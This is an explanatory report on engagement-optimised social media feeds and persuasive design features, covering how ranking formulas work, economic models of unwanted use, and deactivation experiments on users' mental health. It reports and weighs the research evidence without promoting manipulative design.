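# Persuasive design and the responsibility of platforms for harm to users' mental health

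## How engagement-optimised feeds and persuasive features work

Persuasive design means building an interface or system so that it changes what its users do. On social media, the aim is usually to get people to stay longer or come back more often. Companies order the posts in each user's feed with software that predicts what will hold that user's attention, and they add features, such as endless scrolling and notifications, that make it easy to continue and to return.

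People dispute whether these designs damage mental health and whether the companies should be held responsible. In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Researchers still disagree about how large those effects are. Opponents of regulation also argue that regulating feeds means regulating speech. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, concedes in *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* that feeds may do some harm, but argues that heavy regulation invites government control over the flow of information.

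### Why advertising rewards time spent

Most large platforms are free to use and make their money by selling advertising. In the second quarter of 2026 advertising brought in $59.4 billion of Meta's $60.8 billion in revenue, according to Meta (2026). Advertising revenue is the number of impressions (times an ad is shown) multiplied by the average price of an ad. Over the year Meta's impressions rose by 14% and its prices by 12%, which together imply growth of about 28%. Impressions depend on how many people open the apps, how long they stay, and how densely the company places ads among the posts. An extra minute of scrolling makes room for more ads at very little cost. Meta's advertising revenue is only about 18 US cents a day for each of its 3.6 billion daily users, so the gains come from raising that average slightly across a great many people.

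Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, set out the same logic for investors in the company's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026). Li named two drivers of revenue, "engaging experiences" and the company's skill at making money from that engagement. Impressions had grown by 18%, mainly because of engagement and new users and less because of denser advertising. Meta's changes during the quarter raised views of ordinary posts and videos on Facebook by 7% and brought the largest quarterly revenue gain from Facebook product launches in two years. A quarter earlier, Meta (2025) had credited its recommendation systems with 5% more time spent on Facebook and 10% more on Threads, its text-based app.

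Ad revenue does not depend only on how long users stay. Li also reported that showing the same ads to better-chosen people at better-chosen moments had earned Facebook nearly four times as much as adding more ads. A company also gains nothing from a long session today if the user deletes the app next month. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, distinguishes engagement from retention, two measures that public debate tends to merge. Engagement is an action on a single item, such as a click, a like, a comment or the seconds spent watching. Retention is the choice to keep using the platform, which companies measure by daily or monthly active users.

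Platforms use engagement as a stand-in for retention and revenue, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Executives watch retention and revenue, but these measures are of little use to software that has to choose the next post for one person in a fraction of a second. Nobody can trace a month's revenue back to the placing of one post. Engagement can be measured immediately for every post, and people who engage tend to return.

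### From candidate posts to a sorted feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published more about its feed than its rivals have about theirs. It released the code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, and updated it in May. Readers can use X's description (2026) to follow a post from the moment a user opens the app.

The system first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others come from the rest of the platform. To find the second group, a model converts the user's history and every available post into lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters discard duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and anything the user has already seen. This stage can be crude because its purpose is to reduce computation. Narayanan writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay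 that, on a typical platform, it cuts all available posts down to a few hundred.

A second model then estimates, for each remaining post, the chance that this user will take each of fifteen actions. At X, these include liking, replying, reposting, watching a video, lingering on the post and following its author. Four of the actions signal displeasure: marking a post as uninteresting, or muting, blocking or reporting the person who wrote it. The model bases its estimates on past behaviour. Narayanan reduces the method used across the industry to one question: how did users similar to this one engage with posts similar to this one? Platforms quickly collect many records of such behaviour. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half of the videos, generates data on more than half a million videos.

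Next comes the score. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that fixes how much the action counts, and adds up the results:

score = Σ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the model's predicted probability of action i, wᵢ is the weight of that action, and Σ sums over all the actions. People at the company choose the weights, or choose the target that software uses to set them. Changing the weights can reverse the order of a feed even when the users and posts stay the same.

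In an invented example, Post A is a friend's holiday photograph, which the user has a 0.15 chance of liking and a 0.01 chance of commenting on. Post B is a provocative remark about a local school, which the user has a 0.04 chance of liking and a 0.08 chance of commenting on.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts the same as a like | Score if a comment counts as 15 likes |
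|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.16 | 0.15 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.30 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12 | 0.04 + 15 × 0.08 = 1.24 |

With equal weights, the photograph ranks first. If a comment is worth 15 likes, the provocative remark (post B) scores four times as high as the photograph, and it moves ahead once a comment is worth about 1.6 likes. Negative weights lower a post's score. If post B also had a 0.005 chance of being reported, and a report had a weight of −200, its score would fall by one point to 0.24, putting it behind the photograph again.

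Real weights have been at least as lopsided. When Facebook adopted a formula of this kind in 2018, called "meaningful social interactions", it counted one reshare as much as 30 likes. Staff later found that widely shared posts were more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 while leaving comments high, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Twitter's 2023 code gave a like half the weight of a retweet, and a reply that the post's author answered 75 times the weight of a retweet, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. These figures are out of date, and X's description gives the current formula and the signs of the weights but not their values, so outsiders can see what kind of system it is but not what it currently favours.

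After scoring, X's system lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author so that nobody fills the screen, and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. It then sorts the list, keeps the highest-scoring posts and removes any that are deleted, spam or gore. Other platforms follow much the same steps but use different signals. YouTube has ranked mainly by expected watch time since 2012, because its earlier reliance on clicks had filled the site with misleading thumbnails. TikTok treats watching a video to the end as a strong signal.

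A non-personalised feed simply shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The argument for ranking is that such a feed soon contains more posts than users will see. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it introduced ranking, users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. Ranking by predicted engagement also benefits companies because it keeps people on the platform longer. Cunningham and colleagues found this effect in long-running tests by several companies.

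### The features around the feed

Social media companies employ hundreds of psychologists, but Narayanan writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that their ranking models look for patterns in behavioural data and contain very little theory of any kind. The companies apply psychology in the interface instead, and designers have written openly about how to do this.

B. J. Fogg, who ran a laboratory on persuasive technology at Stanford University, set out the field's best-known model in *A behavior model for persuasive design* (2009). The model holds that a person does something only when they have enough motivation, the ability to do it, and a trigger, all at the same moment. The Behavioral Scientist's *The Fogg Behavior Model* explains that Fogg changed "trigger" to "prompt" in 2019 because the older word had acquired bad associations. A designer who cannot make people keener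 to open an app can still make it easier to open, or time the prompt for when they are bored. Designers use the model as a checklist, but it is weak as a scientific theory, since whenever a behaviour fails to occur one can say afterwards that some factor fell short.

Nir Eyal's *Hooked* (2014), a manual for product teams, turns a similar idea into a four-stage loop: trigger, action, variable reward and investment. For example, a user gets a notification that a friend has tagged them in a photograph (the trigger). They open the app (the action) and find something that may be delightful or uninteresting (the variable reward). They then reply or follow a new account (the investment), which gives the app material for its next notification. Eyal argues that after enough repetitions, boredom or loneliness triggers the habit without a notification.

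The concept of variable reward comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's mid-twentieth-century experiments on animals. Pigeons that received food after an unpredictable number of pecks pecked fast and continued long after the food had stopped. Slot machines pay out on a similar schedule. A feed produces something like it without anyone programming it, because even good models predict individual users' reactions poorly. In 2023 Narayanan put the share of recommended posts that users engage with at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. These figures understate how often users like what they see, since people can enjoy a post without reacting to it. Applying the pigeon findings to people using phones is an analogy, which gives a reason to expect persistent checking but not to assume that the checking does harm.

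Endless scrolling loads more posts as the user nears the bottom of the screen. A page that ends, or that has a button for the next page, gives people a moment to decide whether to continue. Without that moment, they carry on unless they decide to stop. Endless scrolling also relies on ranking. Posts from followed accounts run out, but a system that can draw on the whole platform and skips posts the user has already seen always has new ones to add.

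Autoplay does the same for video by starting the next clip before the user has chosen it. It also supplies data to the ranking model. TikTok's users swipe past videos they dislike instead of selecting ones to watch, so every clip yields a signal even if they never press a button. Narayanan connects this to what the industry calls "frictionless design", the deliberate removal of points where a user might pause and exercise judgement.

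Notifications are the clearest example of what Fogg calls prompts, because they reach people who are doing something else. In a year-long test at Facebook, sending extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it by the end. Users can turn notifications off, but few young users do. Cunningham and colleagues cite internal Meta documents from 2022, made public in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, in which young people described it as "overwhelming to try and change their notification settings".

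Visible like counts turn other people's approval into a public number. They give the person who posted a reason to come back and check, and they give everyone else a standard of comparison. According to another internal Meta document from the same lawsuit, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to ask for it. When Meta hid the counts by default and let users restore them, 35% left them hidden. Changing the default raised the share of users with hidden counts almost fiftyfold, although most users still restored them.

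Streaks count how many days in a row a user has done something. On Snapchat, two friends keep a streak going only if both send a picture or video every day, and the count returns to zero if either misses a day. A longer streak gives a user more to lose, and if it ends, the friend loses it too. A teenager may therefore feel obliged to open the app even when nothing in it interests them.

Appearance filters fit the pattern less well. They smooth skin or reshape a face in the camera image, which makes posting a selfie less socially risky, and a steady supply of selfies keeps a feed going. Critics worry less about the time people spend using filters than about people comparing an unaltered face in the mirror with a retouched one on the screen.

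### Problematic use and the measurement of effects

Problematic use is use that a person struggles to control and that disrupts sleep, school, work or relationships. Long hours on an app do not by themselves amount to a disorder. Researchers usually identify problematic use by questionnaire, with questions such as whether someone has tried to cut down and failed, or grows restless when kept offline. Whether it should be called an addiction is contested. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases lists gaming disorder but has no equivalent for social media. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that around one in four people worldwide show signs of problematic or addictive use. Such estimates depend on where researchers set the cutoff, because questionnaires yield a range of scores.

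Comparing heavy users with light ones is not enough to show whether a design causes such trouble. If teenagers who spend five hours a day on Instagram are unhappier than those who spend one, the correlation has at least three possible explanations. The app may make them unhappy, unhappy teenagers may turn to the app, or something else, such as trouble at home, may cause both. Statisticians can adjust only for differences they have measured. In an experiment that assigns people at random to use the app or not, the two groups will be alike on average in every other respect. A later gap in mood must then come from the app or from chance, and a large enough sample can all but rule out chance.

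Companies constantly run such experiments, called A/B tests. They give a new feature to a random set of users and compare them with the rest. Cunningham and colleagues report that these tests typically last one or two weeks before a launch, and that companies withhold the feature from some users for six to twelve months to measure slower effects. If the feature raises the chosen metric, it stays. Through thousands of these small decisions, a product can become very good at holding attention without anyone having made them with a theory of habit in mind.

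Studies measure wellbeing on many different scales, so researchers convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's scores spread. On a ten-point happiness scale with an average of 7 and an SD of 2, about two-thirds of people score between 5 and 9 if the scores follow the usual bell curve. An effect of 0.2 SD is then 0.4 of a point, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. An effect of 0.05 SD is a tenth of a point on this scale, and an experiment needs more than 6,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

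A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them; likewise, an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations could be 0.5 for one person in ten and zero for the rest. They give the example of diet videos, which are harmless to most viewers but may be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder.

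Experiments also rely on the assumption that what happens to one participant does not depend on how the others are treated, which is often false on a social network. A student who leaves Instagram for a month while the rest of the class stays may mostly feel the effect of being left out, which differs from the effect of the whole class leaving together.

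## Why maximising engagement can diverge from what users want

The usual defence of ranking by engagement is that people choose what they like. It relies on what economists call revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they do. If someone watches forty more short videos when they could have messaged a friend, watched a film or gone to bed, the videos were presumably worth more to them than the alternatives. On this view, a company that ranks by engagement serves its users, and one that withholds posts they would click on substitutes its own taste for theirs.

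The defence fails if people do things they would rather not do, or if they stay on a platform only because everyone else is there. Economists and computer scientists have modelled both possibilities, and two groups have tried to measure them.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who puts out a bowl of potato chips. A guest who empties the bowl may have loved the chips or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away, but a host who judges by behaviour alone will refill it. In the paper's model, the platform cares only about its users' happiness but can observe only what they do, so any harm comes from misreading users and not from greed.

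Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. With probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content, an item triggers this self and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. They treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. That self gets an average value v from each item while it is interested. After each item it stays interested with probability q, and once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

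A visit thus has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains the user v − W per item, and an unwanted part, which lasts p/(1 − p) items and loses W per item. Adding them up gives:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The reflective self foresees both parts and does not open the app at all if the total value would be negative.

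Suppose each item takes a minute, W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9. The user then wants ten minutes on average and gains 0.5 from each. Now suppose the platform tries content that is more moreish but no better.

| Moreishness (p) | Wanted minutes | Unwanted minutes | Total minutes | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
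| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Until the last row, every change would look like a success in an A/B test because time spent rises, even though value falls. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally when only moreishness changes. The content that maximises time spent gives the user exactly zero value, and anything more moreish makes the user quit "cold turkey".

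Time spent can also rise because the content is better. If the platform found content that held the reflective self's interest for fifteen minutes instead of ten, with no moreishness, the visit would again last fifteen minutes, but its value would be 7.5. A company that measured only the length of the visit could not tell these two cases apart.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a good guide to value when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. It is a poor guide when the most engaging content is more moreish, or when that content holds people's interest for longer but gives them less value per item, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. One cannot tell from the model which of these conditions holds on Instagram or TikTok.

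Autoplay makes it more likely that impulse keeps people on a platform, because it removes moments when they could reflect on whether to continue. A suggested break makes this less likely. If many people leave as soon as a break interrupts them, impulse was probably keeping them there. Companies can also ask users whether they regret their time on the platform, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that outsiders carry out this check. The institute holds that optimising for short-term engagement does not typically promote long-term value. Kleinberg and colleagues are more guarded, and they warn against making low regret the goal, since someone who never opens an app has no regrets about it but also gets nothing from it.

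### Bonuses, limits and the share of use that people do not want

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes an experiment to measure unwanted use among about 2,000 American adults between March and July 2020. An app on the participants' Android phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not on TikTok.

The three economists define addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using an app today increases the desire to use it later. A self-control problem means that people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance. Either can exist alone. Someone learning the piano forms a habit without regretting it, and someone may overeat at a party without wanting more the next day. Asking people in a survey whether they feel addicted cannot separate the two, so the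 economists assigned two treatments at random and independently of each other.

The first treatment paid participants $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. This is evidence of habit, because if use depended only on the current price, the difference would have disappeared when the payments stopped.

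The second treatment let participants set daily time limits for their own apps. The limits took effect the next day, and most participants could not override them immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, and a person without self-control problems would have no reason to restrict their own use this way. Yet 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits until the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

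Allcott and colleagues then combined the two results. The bonus of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, which showed how strongly people respond to price. The limits at first cut use by about 24 minutes a day. On a straight-line demand curve, a price of $1.09 an hour would have the same effect, so temptation increases use as much as a subsidy of $1.09 an hour would. Given the measured strength of habit, this effect roughly doubles to 48 minutes in the long run, because giving in today makes the apps more attractive next week. Participants used the apps for 153 minutes a day at the start, so the economists attribute 31% of use to self-control problems.

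The 16% reduction is an experimental result, while the 31% is an extrapolation from it. According to the model, the effect of the limits should grow as old habits fade, but in the experiment it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have declined. The estimate also depends on other assumptions, such as that the limits removed all temptation. If they removed only part of it, the true share is larger.

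The excess also varies widely around the average. A later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), puts it at less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

None of this shows that a particular design causes the excess use. The experiment changed payments and limits but left the apps as they were, and people might overuse a non-personalised feed too. The brief proposes classing an individual feature as addictive, rather than merely engaging, if users would choose in advance to do without it. The economists call for more research on that distinction, which matters for policy and lawsuits.

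People can overuse apps and still be better off with them than without them. The brief puts the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American users, but cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to them. Economists usually estimate a platform's worth by asking how much people would need to be paid to leave it while everyone else stays.

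### The price of leaving alone and the price of everyone leaving

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) argues that asking people how much they would need to be paid to quit a platform overstates what it is worth to them. Someone who quits TikTok while their friends stay loses the app and is also left out when their friends talk about what they saw there. The payment they ask for covers both losses, but nobody would suffer the second if TikTok did not exist.

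The economists separated the two in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while others kept using theirs. They then asked the same question, but told users to assume that all other participating students at their university had been offered money to deactivate too. Finally, they asked how much users would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants, including themselves, deactivate. To give students a reason to answer honestly, the researchers told them that their choices might be carried out for real money.

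| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving when others have been asked to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

Taken at face value, the answers to the first and last questions mean that the average TikTok user is $24 worse off than in a world without TikTok, but would be $79 worse off as the only one without it. Staying is therefore the sensible choice, even for a user with perfect self-control. The economists call this a product market trap. It resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result they all dislike. Their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that 83% of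 the students who did not use TikTok would also pay for others to leave. Among users who wished a platform gone, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out.

We can be more confident in the gap between the prices than in the exact figures. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people willing to give up an app may like it less than others. The mass deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45%. Bursztyn and colleagues found that participants who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, which suggests that doubt about the mass deactivation made the estimates overstate the platform's value.

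Another check used map apps, where fear of missing out should not matter. Students still placed a high positive value on these apps when asked about everyone giving them up, so the method does not make every product look like a trap. But this value was significantly lower than the one they gave when asked about giving up the apps alone, which suggests that something besides fear of missing out affects the answers. In a plain survey question, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform. By that measure, users resent Instagram more than TikTok, whereas the prices suggest the opposite.

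### The retention reply

People who have worked on feeds object that these models describe a company that maximises clicks and time spent, when real companies want users who come back for years. In Lawfare, writers with two decades of experience working at and studying large platforms dispute the assumption that companies pursue engagement even at the expense of users' wellbeing. A company that loses users because its feed disappoints them has a reason to improve the feed even if no law requires it.

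Some evidence suggests that showing users less low-quality content can reduce engagement at first but increase it later. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but had risen above that of a comparison group by three months. Facebook tested the opposite change, giving a random group of users a feed with fewer of the signals that push down clickbait and other low-quality posts. These users were more active than others after one month, with about 0.4% more views, but less active after two years. Most platforms now give such quality signals substantial weight.

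The two-year result also shows how a company could miss the problem. Launch tests usually last less than a month, and after a month Facebook's figures still favoured the worse feed.

Even a company that watches retention closely will correct only what drives people away. In the worked example above, the user keeps opening the app until its value reaches zero, so watching retention stops the feed from becoming worse than nothing but does not make it good. Retention is a somewhat better signal when users differ, because those with better alternatives leave sooner. At a moreishness of 0.75, a user whose alternatives were worth 1.2 a minute instead of 1 would already have left. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore treat longer visits combined with falling user numbers as a sign of junk content.

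In a collective trap, retention is a poor measure of satisfaction. The students who would pay to be rid of TikTok would also need to be paid $55 to quit on their own, so they look like loyal users in a company's records. Bursztyn and colleagues add that such a market rewards a company for making it more painful to be off its platform. Snapchat's streaks may have that effect, whether or not the company intends it.

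### From regretted time to mental health

All three models measure value by what people prefer, on reflection or when money is at stake, which is different from measuring their mental health. A person can regret watching an hour of videos every night and still be in good spirits. A person with an eating disorder can seek out diet videos, feel no regret and become more ill. Under these models, the first case counts as a loss and the second as a success.

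In the bonus experiment, participants who received the bonus reported fewer signs of addiction, and their score on an overall index of wellbeing rose by 0.09 SD. Most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. Among participants who could set limits, even the overall gain was not statistically significant. Substantial overuse can therefore have little measurable effect on mood, at least over the six weeks or less that the surveys covered.

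These results come from adults with an average age of 34, in the first months of the pandemic and before short videos had spread to most apps. The data include nobody under 18, but Allcott and colleagues suspect that teenagers form habits more easily and are less aware of their own lapses, though they may also gain more from being connected to their friends. The theory is also harder to apply to teenagers because they may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, and without such views there is no reflective preference to compare their behaviour with.

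The models undermine the inference that heavy use means users benefit, and with it the argument that users who stay have consented to the design. They don't show whether the unwanted time makes anyone ill. Researchers can test that by changing how much people use a platform and measuring their mental health afterwards, as deactivation studies do.

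## Experiments in which people stop using the platforms

In a deactivation study, researchers pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform for a time and compare them with users who stay. Most early studies were small, with 130 to 900 participants, and all of these small studies relied on self-reported mood. Two much larger studies took place before American elections.

### Facebook and Instagram before two US elections

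For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had 580 Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections and compared them with a control group of 1,081. Those who deactivated spent more time watching television alone and more time with family and friends. They knew less about the news, but their political views became less polarised. Their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. After the experiment they still used Facebook much less than the control group, and they put a lower price on access to it.

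Two of the same economists led a far larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. Meta recruited them and switched off their accounts, and some of its staff are co-authors. The academics took no pay and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta had no power to block publication. (Meta also ran a deactivation study of its own, which belongs with the companies' internal research.)

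The researchers offered a random 27% of participants (the deactivation group) $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest (the control group) $25 to stay off for only the first week. Asking both groups to deactivate made it less likely that their survey answers would differ just because one group had been in a study about quitting. The comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away. On a typical day in those weeks, 15–20% of the deactivation group used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group.

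Participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. On an index of the three answers, leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 SD and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The gains were largest for happiness, and the effects on anxiety were not statistically significant. The researchers also tested dozens of political outcomes, which made it more likely that some result would look significant by chance. After a correction for this, the Facebook result is still statistically significant, but the Instagram result is not.

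The effects may be larger in some groups than on average. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram brought a gain of 0.111 SD, more than twice the estimate for any other group of Instagram users. The gains from leaving Facebook were larger among people over 35. The researchers had not registered these comparisons in advance, and the differences between the four Instagram groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the finding about young women needs to be replicated.

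An improvement of 0.060 SD would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. Psychological interventions such as mindfulness training improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average, according to a review of 419 trials that Allcott and colleagues cite. The effect looks larger relative to the control group's emotional state, which worsened by 0.07 to 0.09 SD around the election. Leaving Facebook offset more than half of that decline.

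The participants were unusual. Meta showed the Facebook invitation to 10.6 million users, and fewer than 1% finished the study. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users in race, education, party and platform use, but they could not adjust for people's willingness to give up Facebook for $25 a week. They also tested two non-experimental methods, comparing heavy users with light ones and following the same people over time. Both gave wrong answers, sometimes in the wrong direction.

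### Blocking the internet on the phone

A more drastic break had larger effects. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 American and Canadian iPhone owners, with an average age of 32, to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and use computers. About half started at once, and the others served as a control group for two weeks before starting.

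Participants received the same payment whether or not they kept the block on, and only 119 (25.5%) kept it on for at least ten of the fourteen days. Even so, average screen time in the first group fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Across both groups, wellbeing improved by 0.45, mental health by 0.56 and accuracy on a computerised attention test by 0.23. Participants reported spending more time socialising in person, exercising and being outdoors.

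These figures and the election results use different units. Castelo and colleagues divided the average change by the SD of the changes, whereas Allcott and colleagues divided it by the SD of people's scores. The first method usually gives bigger numbers, because people who start out happier tend to stay that way, so changes vary less than scores. The published averages for the first two weeks allow a conversion to SDs of scores. After subtracting the control group's small change, the gains are roughly 0.27 SD for wellbeing and 0.39 SD for mental health, still several times the Facebook effect.

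Participants' expectations may explain part of the difference. Most participants (83%) were keen to use their phones less, and all knew the study was about smartphones and wellbeing. Castelo and colleagues note that the improvement in depression symptoms was larger than the average effect of antidepressants, but warn that the samples and treatments are very different. Drug trials also give the control group a placebo, and this experiment had no equivalent. The attention test, which is harder to influence by wishful thinking, showed the smallest gain. About 30% of participants had also dropped out by the first follow-up, and those who completed the study had started with better mental health than those who left.

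### Whether longer breaks help more

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, published one in early 2024 that covered 27 social media experiments. On average, people with less exposure to social media did better by 0.088 standard deviations, but the margin of error just included zero. Ferguson concluded that researchers should not use experiments to support claims that social media affects mental health.

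Zach Rausch and Jonathan Haidt replied to Ferguson in *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (After Babel, 2024). Haidt is a social psychologist whose book *The Anxious Generation* blames phones and social media for much of the decline in teenagers' mental health. Rausch and Haidt argued that Ferguson should not have averaged experiments as different as ten minutes of looking at Facebook in a laboratory and a month without it. They said the length of a break matters because heavy users who stop may go through withdrawal, with anxiety, irritability and poor sleep that peak after a few days and can last two weeks. If so, people who feel worse after a day offline are showing signs of dependence, which Ferguson's method counts as a benefit of social media.

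Rausch and Haidt sorted the 27 studies by type and length and at first calculated simple averages with no margins of error. Jané (2024), in *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”*, criticised this as poor statistics and recalculated the results. Rausch and Haidt then added weighted averages. In the table, positive numbers mean that people did better with less social media, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

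| Type of study | After Babel | Jané |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks or more | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) | 0.18 (−0.005 to 0.36) |
| One week | 0.08 (−0.21 to 0.37) | 0.15 (−0.10 to 0.41) |
| Less than one week | −0.17 (−0.28 to −0.05) | −0.17 (−0.44 to 0.10) |
| Brief exposure, mostly in a laboratory | 0.12 (−0.09 to 0.34) | 0.08 (−0.15 to 0.32) |

The averages are similar, and the disagreement is mainly about how certain they are. Jané's intervals are mostly wider, and for long breaks the interval only just includes zero. Jané also estimated how much the true effect varies between studies. Even for long breaks, the true effect in any one study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.30 to 0.65, so the average is of little use for predicting the next study's result.

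The result also depends on where the dividing line is drawn. In Jané's *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this* (2024), moving it from "two weeks or more" to "more than two weeks" cuts the effect by about half. A separate re-analysis by Thrul and colleagues drew the line at one week and got −0.17 for shorter breaks and 0.17 for longer ones. Jané objected that this line was arbitrary too and that Ferguson's data contained mistakes. Rausch and Haidt agree about the mistakes, and in a later After Babel post they listed five types of error and argued that all of them pushed the result towards zero. Jané has since started a continuously updated meta-analysis that treats anxiety and depression separately. In *A Response to Jonathan Haidt’s Response* (2024), Jané accepts that social media probably does some harm on average, but doubts that these trials can show it convincingly.

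The withdrawal explanation fits the pattern in the table, but so do others. Study length was not randomized, and longer studies may also differ in their participants, their questions and how much people give up. The two election experiments were among the longest and by far the most precise, yet their effects of 0.04 to 0.09 SD are below the average for long breaks, perhaps because each experiment removed only one platform.

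Following the same people day by day is a better test. Castelo and colleagues sent participants text messages asking about their mood four times a week. Mood rose gradually during the block, as it would if benefits took time to build up. Over the whole fortnight it was higher than in the control group, at 6.6 against 6.0 on a ten-point scale, which is hard to reconcile with two weeks of withdrawal, although the group was also slightly happier at the start. In a seven-day German experiment described in *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, people who cut their phone use by an hour a day benefited more than people who gave up their phones, and the difference was still there four months later. A smaller cut may cause less withdrawal, or it may be easier to keep up.

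Later reviews have not resolved the disagreement. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) counts Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) and Cheng and colleagues (2026) among the critics who doubt that social media explains the decline in teenagers' mental health, partly because of the small effects in these trials. Haidt and Rausch (2026) dispute that the effects are small. The evidence so far suggests that breaks of several weeks have a modest benefit on average, but there is no reason in it to expect a benefit from a day or two offline.

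### What a small average effect can mean

A shift too small for most people to notice can still matter at the extremes. Suppose that scores for psychological distress in a population follow the bell curve, and that anyone more than 2 SD above the average needs help. About 2.3% of people are over that line. Now suppose that using a platform raises everyone's distress by 0.06 SD. The line is then only 1.94 SD above the new average, and about 2.6% of people are over it. With Φ(z) as the share of a bell curve that lies below z:

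[1 − Φ(1.94)] − [1 − Φ(2)] = 0.0262 − 0.0228 = 0.0034

That is about 3,400 more people per million, or a rise of 15% in the number over the line.

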